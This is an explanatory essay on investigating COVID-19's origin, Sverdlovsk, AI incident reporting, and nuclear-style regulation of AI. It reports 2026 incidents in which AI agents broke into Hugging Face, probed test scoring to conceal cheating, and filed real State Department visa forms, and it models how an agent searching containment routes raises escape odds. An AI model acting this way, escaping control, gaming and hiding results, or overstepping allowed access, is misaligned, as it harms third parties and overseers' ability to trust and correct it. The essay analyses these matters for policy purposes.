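American intelligence analysts use "low confidence" to mean that their information is thin, fragmentary or hard to interpret. The term is not a probability, so an agency could favor the accident explanation with low confidence while thinking it only slightly more likely than not. The German intelligence service did give a probability, but it has not published its reasoning.

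In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided, said that COVID-19 most likely originated from a laboratory. Klepper (2025), in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reports that the agency had no new intelligence, and that the Biden administration had requested the review, which Donald Trump's new CIA director then released. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the accident hypothesis, emphasises that every agency known to have changed its position has moved towards a laboratory origin. This pattern would be stronger evidence for an accident if the CIA had moved because of new evidence.

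The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a lab accident the "true origins" of COVID-19. Khollam's *White House reignites COVID-19 lab leak debate with explosive claims against Fauci* (2026) reports that the administration argues, among other things, that the virus has a feature not seen in nature and that it was introduced into people only once. The WHO's advisory group disagrees with both arguments, saying that furin cleavage sites occur in other coronaviruses and accepting the evidence for two introductions.

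The newest documents have not brought agreement. After a lawsuit, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, released a January 2025 memo in June 2026. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* says the memo calls both hypotheses plausible. That same week, ODNI published a statement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, accusing Anthony Fauci, who had led the American institute that funded some of the Wuhan research, of misleading Congress. Fauci has denied similar accusations and considers both origins possible, though he leans towards an animal origin. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) notes that nobody had independently verified the newly released documents.

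### Why the question is still open

The first international mission devoted to the origin of COVID-19 reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after officials had closed and disinfected the market. The institute's staff assured the investigators that they followed proper procedures, but the investigators did not inspect the laboratories.

China has also withheld data that bear on both hypotheses. It has not given the WHO hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan, or the laboratories' records. Chinese scientists released important genetic data from the market only in 2023. The advisory group, chaired by Marietjie Venter, had no power to compel anyone, and WHO (2025) could only appeal again for the missing information. China's government now says the work on its territory is finished and investigators should look at other countries. The United States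 also refused to give the WHO the information behind its intelligence reports. A letter from ODNI (2026) lists seven other American agencies that withheld parts of the memos released that month.

China's secrecy, often taken as a sign of guilt, is evidence of an accident only to the extent that an innocent Chinese government would have been more open. Suppose a guilty government would withhold the records 95 per cent of the time and an innocent one 90 per cent. Someone who thought the two origins equally likely should then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to only 51 per cent. If an innocent government would withhold them half the time, the estimate should rise to about 66 per cent. The first assumption seems closer to the truth, since China also withheld information about the market that might have supported an animal origin.

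Many of the people who took a public position on the virus's origin had a stake in the answer. In early 2020 a group of scientists wrote in *The Lancet* that researchers had overwhelmingly concluded that the virus came from wildlife. Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, helped to organise the letter and later joined the 2021 mission to Wuhan. *The New Atlantis* calls the supposed consensus "tenuous at best". By spring 2021, after media outlets and experts had dismissed the accident hypothesis for a year, the White House took it seriously enough to open an inquiry. The experts' early certainty made their later statements easier to distrust, even when they had better evidence.

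American intelligence agencies were not trying very hard either. Hart quotes an October 2023 memo that listed the main gaps in their knowledge and recorded "No specific action planned" for the first two. The January 2025 memo promised a new panel of outside experts, but U.S. Right to Know could not establish whether the panel ever met.

Critics of the WHO's report, quoted by IPS (2025), said it added almost nothing to what independent investigators had already found. This criticism is harsh, because the advisory group could not analyse data it did not have. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the group's original 27 members repeated that most of the published evidence supports an animal origin.

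### How the truth about Sverdlovsk came out

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence suspected a nearby military laboratory. Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American audiences as late as 1988, and some eminent Western scientists found it plausible. The KGB had taken the hospital's records, but two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

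Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. That year and the next, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues visited the city, interviewed survivors and relatives, and plotted where each victim had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran downwind from the laboratory for about four kilometres. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it.

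The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak shows that a government can hide a laboratory accident for thirteen years and convince some independent experts of a false explanation, but it doesn't show whether China has done so. Investigators established the truth only after the Soviet Union fell, with the help of some evidence that the KGB had missed. Even with a similar political change and similar evidence, the origin of COVID-19 might be harder to establish. Anthrax almost never passes between people, so each victim in Sverdlovsk had been somewhere the spores reached. COVID-19 spreads easily between people, so a cluster of cases may only show where an infected person happened to start a large outbreak.

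### New rules without an answer

Governments changed their policies without waiting to learn how the pandemic began. In February 2020 China banned the trade in wild land animals for food. The United States later barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years because the institute had not handed over records of its research. Florida banned gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens in 2023, and the federal government restricted it in 2025 and 2026.

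Georgetown Security Studies Review defends acting on the possibility of a laboratory leak. This is reasonable, since the case for stricter laboratory rules never depended on COVID-19. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the danger in 2014 from records of other accidents. But the possibility that the virus came from the wildlife trade also justifies regulating that trade, and a government cannot determine from either possibility how strict its rules should be. A funder can, however, punish a grantee for withholding records without knowing what they contain.

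### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

Outsiders learned much more and much faster about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face than about the origin of COVID-19. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026, about six weeks after the intrusion. Two non-profits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the same day. Unlike a virus, the agents left a record of their plans, and METR reported that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

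Outside investigators also changed the explanation of the agents' behaviour. Early accounts said that the agents wanted a good score on a hacking test. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises an argument by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who cite METR's finding that the agents tried to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the agents wanted to hide their cheating as well as cheat. Developers who believed the early accounts might only have sealed the test environment better, but the later explanation also gives them a reason to check whether models deceive the people who supervise them.

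Other incidents took longer to emerge. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reports that Anthropic found its three breaches by searching the records of past tests after it learned what had happened at OpenAI. In another case, a model was supposed to complete a practice version of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted the form there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and that Anthropic disclosed them in October. The department processed none of them.

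Good logs let a company reconstruct an incident months later, but the company decides who sees them. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the voluntary investigations produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. OpenAI deserves credit for letting METR and Redwood investigate, since China allowed nothing comparable in Wuhan, but its cooperation is weaker evidence of what a company would do after an accident that could bankrupt it.

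The questions investigators ask matter as well as their access to the logs. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that an inquiry into why the agents misbehaved may help the company defend itself. They want investigators to examine how managers designed the test. Branch (2026) lists some of the managers' decisions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, including the decision to run the test with safeguards switched off. Both inquiries are necessary, because the test's bad design explains how the agents got out but not why they tried to conceal what they were doing.

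### Accident boards and the duty to report

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator of serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Airliners must carry recorders that can survive a crash. NTSB investigators take custody of these recorders and can demand documents and testimony. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical knowledge to the investigation but don't write its conclusions.

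The board's job is to find the probable cause of an accident and recommend changes. It can't fine anyone or make rules, and courts can't use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. These limits make it easier for people to admit mistakes. The Hugging Face incident has instead attracted inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Some of them can compel evidence, but Arnold and Llerena say that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. A company facing so many possible penalties also has good reason to say as little as it can.

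An accident investigation board for AI would need to solve some problems that aviation has largely settled. It would need a rule about which logs developers must keep, because otherwise investigators might not have the records they need. Investigators would also see trade secrets and methods of attack. Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for confidential information, clear triggers for opening an investigation, and limits that keep it to the incident in question. NTSB investigations commonly take a year or more, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period, so the board would have to publish early findings.

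An accident has to be reported before anyone else can investigate it. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can also count if it reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. GovAI reports that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.

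These thresholds leave out many of the near misses that would be most useful to other developers. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for doing so. Three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, but Hoefer notes that these are voluntary.

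### What investigation rights could achieve

COVID-19 supports the case for agreeing on investigators' rights of access before an accident. Afterwards, whoever holds the evidence knows what it might show, and a request to see it can sound like an accusation. This is less likely if the request is made under a rule that already applies to everyone. International aviation has worked this way for decades. The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part.

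Such rights would not guarantee agreement. When an EgyptAir flight crashed off Massachusetts in 1999, the NTSB attributed the crash to the co-pilot's actions, while Egypt blamed a mechanical failure. But investigators had recovered the flight recorders, so outsiders could judge both explanations against the same data. Governments can also break their promises, as Iran did when it stopped cooperating with nuclear inspectors. The rights are therefore easiest to enforce within a country, where a court can order a company to hand over its logs. If an American company's AI agent caused serious damage in China, or a Chinese company's agent did so in the United States, the two governments would have only their unfinished incident channel, which gives neither the right to investigate.

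We can't use the history of COVID-19 to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. Proof of a laboratory accident in Wuhan would raise estimates of the danger from virology, but it would not show whether an AI system could escape human control or how much harm it could do. We would also have no more reason to trust AI companies' test environments if the virus proved to have come from a raccoon dog. AI incidents are better evidence of the danger from AI, provided people can see the records.

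## AI as a commercial product that can act on its own

AI companies sell their systems to millions of customers, whereas nobody sells nuclear weapons to the public and enhanced viruses have almost no buyers. Some of these AI systems have broken into computers that nobody told them to attack. Several lessons from the nuclear arms race and gain-of-function research apply less well to AI because it is a product, companies own it, and it can act on its own.

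### The price of holding back

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter and, according to Anthropic, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports from the company's filing that by the end of October its sales were running at $81 billion a year, $10 billion higher than a month before. About 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, though the two companies count revenue differently.

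It is harder to say how much people use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an August 2024 study. It found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has presumably grown a great deal since. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the combined sales rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year by August 2026.

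If Anthropic switched off all its models, it would lose about $220 million a day. Most proposals for restraint would stop companies from training stronger models but let them keep selling existing ones, so the companies would lose growth. If Anthropic's annual sales rate kept rising by $10 billion a month and all the growth depended on new models, a one-month pause would cost the company about $830 million in every later month until it caught up. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the growth comes from new customers for existing models.

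The companies have also committed to spending money they have not yet earned. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $518 billion or more. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion*, so it depends on investors who expect it to keep growing. In November, Anthropic gained public shareholders through the largest share sale on record (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

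Earlier agreements required much smaller sacrifices than a long halt to frontier AI development would. Most countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no bomb programme to give up, and the flu researchers who paused in 2012 lost a year of follow-up experiments. A long AI halt would hurt shareholders, chipmakers, data centre builders and customers who had planned around better models, and all of them can lobby against it.

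Companies can also benefit commercially from caution. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, outlasted two more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its permit and then closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But social media companies competed by making their feeds more compelling and faced few consequences for any harm, because nobody could easily trace it to a product. If an AI agent breaks into a particular company's computers, the harm is easier to trace, as it is in a car crash, than if a model gives a terrorist some useful advice months before an attack, which is more like the social media case.

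### Limits on only the most capable models

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy. An essay in AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and that the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics is the bomb. Governments could therefore build a control system around one use. The essay proposes leaving the regulation of AI to bodies that already oversee particular fields, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. It accepts that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but argues that a doctorate in physics might too, and that nobody regulates doctorates like weapons.

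The comparison with doctorates is weak, because a university takes years to train one physicist, while a company can offer the same model to millions of people in a day. Regulating by field also leaves gaps. The drug regulator can judge an AI system that reads X-rays, but the ability to break into computers is not specific to one field, and no field's regulator is responsible for what happens during training.

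Supporters of limits reply that governments could restrict only the most capable systems and leave translation software and medical imaging alone. Both critical essays concede part of this. Klyman and Piliero say that a regime might control who can build cutting-edge models, because building them takes so many chips, but they think it is nearly impossible to prevent misuse of a model once it exists. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, could give its owner the kind of lasting advantage that the first nuclear weapons gave.

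The general-purpose argument helps explain why limits would be expensive, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. The owner of an ordinary nuclear power station has no use for weapons-grade uranium, and so loses nothing under a rule against it. But an AI company makes its money from its best models, and a model that is very good at finding and repairing flaws in software is also likely to be good at exploiting them. A limit on the most dangerous systems would therefore restrict the products customers most want.

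The American government has already made AI companies restrict their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release, according to Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism*. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open-weight models.

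### Who should own a dangerous technology

In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues that governments should own AI. He notes that no government lets a company build, own or sell a nuclear weapon, yet companies are free to develop a technology that one of their own chief executives compares to weapons material. He proposes that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he calls outlandish, because the EU has shown that it takes regulation seriously.

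His history is broadly right but leaves out that companies did much of the work. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the Hanford plutonium works during the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the American government the sole owner of fissile material, and the government decided how to use it, but contractors still operate its weapons plants. A government could make a similar arrangement with an AI developer without buying the company.

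Buying Anthropic would be difficult. At its listing price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, several times the EU's annual budget, and the American government could block the sale on security grounds. Even after a sale, Anthropic's competitors would remain privately owned and continue as before. One reader replied to Daalder that the state doesn't need to own a company to control it, since it already has power over the owners' bank accounts and shares.

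Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, is more concerned with who makes the decisions. She sees an important difference between a president's power to order a nuclear launch and a chief executive's power to release a model. Voters choose the president. Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can begin to remove one who is unfit, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. Chief executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Many people already think the nuclear arrangement gives one person too much power, and some nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

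The contrast is slightly overstated. Impeachment takes weeks, so it could not stop a launch, and a company's directors can dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors revolted and he was back within five days. That supports Gibbons's argument, because the board could not use its formal power against the wishes of people with a financial stake in the company. But the government's conditions on cybersecurity abilities show that American executives no longer decide every release alone.

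Gibbons also compares how governments handle nuclear weapons with how companies handle AI models. American nuclear planners use the word "surety" for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control, and armed forces guard the weapons so that nobody else can get them. AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. Gibbons argues that if a model were as dangerous as a warhead, it would need the same protection, and she doubts that a product on general sale could be protected that way.

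State ownership would remove the pressure to sell, but it would put an extremely powerful technology in the hands of whoever was in office, and the armed forces would probably be among its first users. Anthropic lost a contract with the Department of Defense because it would not drop its limits on the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which courts have found unlawful. A government-owned laboratory could not have refused the department's demand or challenged the label in court.

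Nuclear history gives good reason to worry about military racing under state control. Governments' complete control of nuclear weapons has kept them away from companies and, so far, from terrorists, but it did little to restrain the governments themselves, whose combined stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, one of Klyman and Piliero's precedents, makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, so governments license and supervise private launches. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to control AI developers without owning them. It would also make governments' promises to their rivals easier to believe.

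### When the hazard looks for a way out

An AI agent can work towards a goal through a series of steps it chooses, which may include some that its operators have forbidden. Plutonium does nothing until somebody uses it, and a virus has no plan, although natural selection can carry it past a vaccine.

An AI agent can search for a way out of containment, which makes an escape more likely than it would be by accident alone. Suppose a sealed test environment has 100 possible routes to the internet, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw, independently of the others. An accident that tests one route at random leads to an escape 1 per cent of the time. An agent that tries every route finds an opening with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. To bring that back to 1 per cent, engineers would have to make a flaw in each route about a hundred times less likely. Records of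 laboratory accidents, in which nothing was trying to escape, are therefore a poor guide to how well the same number of barriers would hold an agent.

Deterrence also becomes harder, because it works by threatening the decision-maker with a loss. In 1962 Khrushchev had a country to lose, but an agent that breaks into a foreign power grid has no cities or citizens, and its developer's government may not know about the attack. Retaliation would punish people who did not order the attack, while accepting that the agent acted alone would let other governments use the same excuse for attacks they did order. Threats can still make developers and their governments more careful beforehand, but they can't change the behaviour of an agent that is already out of their control.

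Some researchers expect more AI agents to act on their own. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, suggests thinking about independent agents as we think about domesticating animals. To shut down a harmful agent, somebody would have to trace the harm to it, find the person responsible and the hardware it was running on, and be able to force that hardware off, even though it might be in a country that would not help. The conditions he lists matter most when an agent runs on computers its developer doesn't control, which was not the case in the known incidents of 2026.

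Sceptics think it is a mistake to talk about AI this way. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the real issues. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which a system's aims diverge disastrously from its operators', a speculative risk. They argue that a company would not give a system an important job until it had done well in less important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail those early trials. Engineers can also limit a system by giving it access only to what its task requires, stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and making its actions reversible.

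The sceptics are right that words like "rogue" can make a company's carelessness look like an act of nature. But whether an agent really wants anything makes little difference to containment. A chess program has no desires, but it will still exploit a weakness its opponent leaves. The 2026 incidents also count against the argument about gradual trust, because nobody had given the agents access to the systems they entered.

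Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the incidents in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They say known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and they fault OpenAI for not using them. But they reject the view, common among security specialists, that decades-old precautions are enough. They think controlling agents is an unsolved problem, and that control will keep up with the agents' abilities only if companies invest in it. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

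### What the rules for nuclear reactors would require

Nuclear power is a closer match than the bomb for accidents involving commercial AI. Companies run reactors for profit, the public benefits, and a serious failure can harm people who had no say. Governments regulate nuclear power through licensing, proof of safety, and liability. Altman has suggested an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American reactors. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer the comparison with nuclear power, and note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to build power stations. The harm from a badly run reactor falls mainly on the country that built it, so a government gains little by being careless.

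An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor and another to run it. The agency keeps inspectors at every working plant and can order a shutdown. Under an equivalent system for AI, a company would need permission to begin a large training run and again to release the model, and inspectors would work inside the company in between. Several of the studies that Hatz reviews recommend a single outside regulator with real technical expertise to oversee AI systems from development through use. That regulator should probably not also be responsible for promoting the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission, the first American nuclear regulator, had both jobs, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely for that reason.

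The applicant also has to show that its reactor is safe enough. Engineers list the ways the reactor could fail, estimate how often each pump, valve and generator breaks down, and combine the figures. A common American benchmark is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor per year. For roughly 95 reactors, that would mean no more than about one such accident a century. Some researchers want AI developers to meet the same kind of standard.

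No developer can yet meet nuclear standards of proof for the worst risks. Nobody has decades of failure records for the parts of a neural network, so a developer has to rely on tests of the whole model. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model takes a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without any such action, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test. Unlike a pump, a model may behave differently when it is being inspected, and researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models. A regulator that insisted on nuclear standards would have to refuse permission for the most capable models until the science improved, so a strict licensing rule could amount to a pause.

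The third part of the system limits what the industry has to pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American reactor operator must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together this comes to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims. In a major accident, victims do not have to prove that anyone was negligent. The act was meant to protect the public and to persuade companies to enter a business that no insurer would fully cover.

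A law like this for AI would require developers to buy insurance and pay into a common fund, and victims could claim from the fund without proving that a developer was at fault. The shared contribution may be the most useful part because it would give each company a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, which AI developers mostly lack. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American reactor operators set up an institute that inspects its members' plants.

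The cap on liability is harder to defend. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion can't lose more than that, so even with unlimited liability its own expected loss is only $15 billion. If the law capped its payments at $16 billion, its expected loss would fall to $160 million, less than Anthropic now takes in on an average day. Liability gives companies good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it has much less effect on disasters larger than the company. Nuclear law does not rely on liability to prevent disasters of that size, because it requires operators to get a licence first.

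Lawmakers would also have to decide who counts as the operator. A nuclear reactor has a single operator, but an AI developer may sell access to a model to another company, whose customer gives it a harmful instruction. Making the developer pay for all the damage would be simple and would encourage caution, but it would be harder to justify for a model whose weights anyone can download and alter.

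### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer nuclear power to nuclear weapons as a comparison, but they mostly compare AI to electricity. Electricity eventually transformed the economy, but it made little difference to measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. Researchers may invent better methods quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and people have to change how they work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

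On this view, governments have time to regulate AI one use at a time, as they did with steamboats, meat-packing and aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes export controls on chips, licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing weights. They expect such measures to fail as training gets cheaper, and to do harm in the meantime by leaving a few companies in control. If most software relied on one or two models, a single flaw could affect all of it, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

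They would rather make society more resilient to shocks. They would control access to dangerous materials and equipment in case a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, and improve email filters to protect against phishing. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems, which would be useful even if their view of AI is wrong. These measures don't require developers to stop, so they avoid most of the commercial cost of a halt.

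*AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens), one of many replies to the essay, suggests that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true. The revenue figures are mixed evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, which looks unlike the spread of electricity. But much of Anthropic's growth comes from a tool for programmers, who can adopt new software quickly and usually undo its mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or courts will adopt AI.

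A more serious difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mainly from deployment, when businesses and the public start to use a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that causes harm before its developer sells it. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which governments may adopt faster than hospitals adopt commercial systems.

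Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that policies suited to normal technology could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and that policies suited to superintelligence could make normal technology harder to control. For now, they would cautiously encourage open models and competition, while governments prepare to change course if AI develops differently than the two expect. But a government that changed course could not recall model weights that people had already downloaded. Licences would in principle be easier to repeal, but the few companies that held them would have strong reasons to resist losing their advantage.
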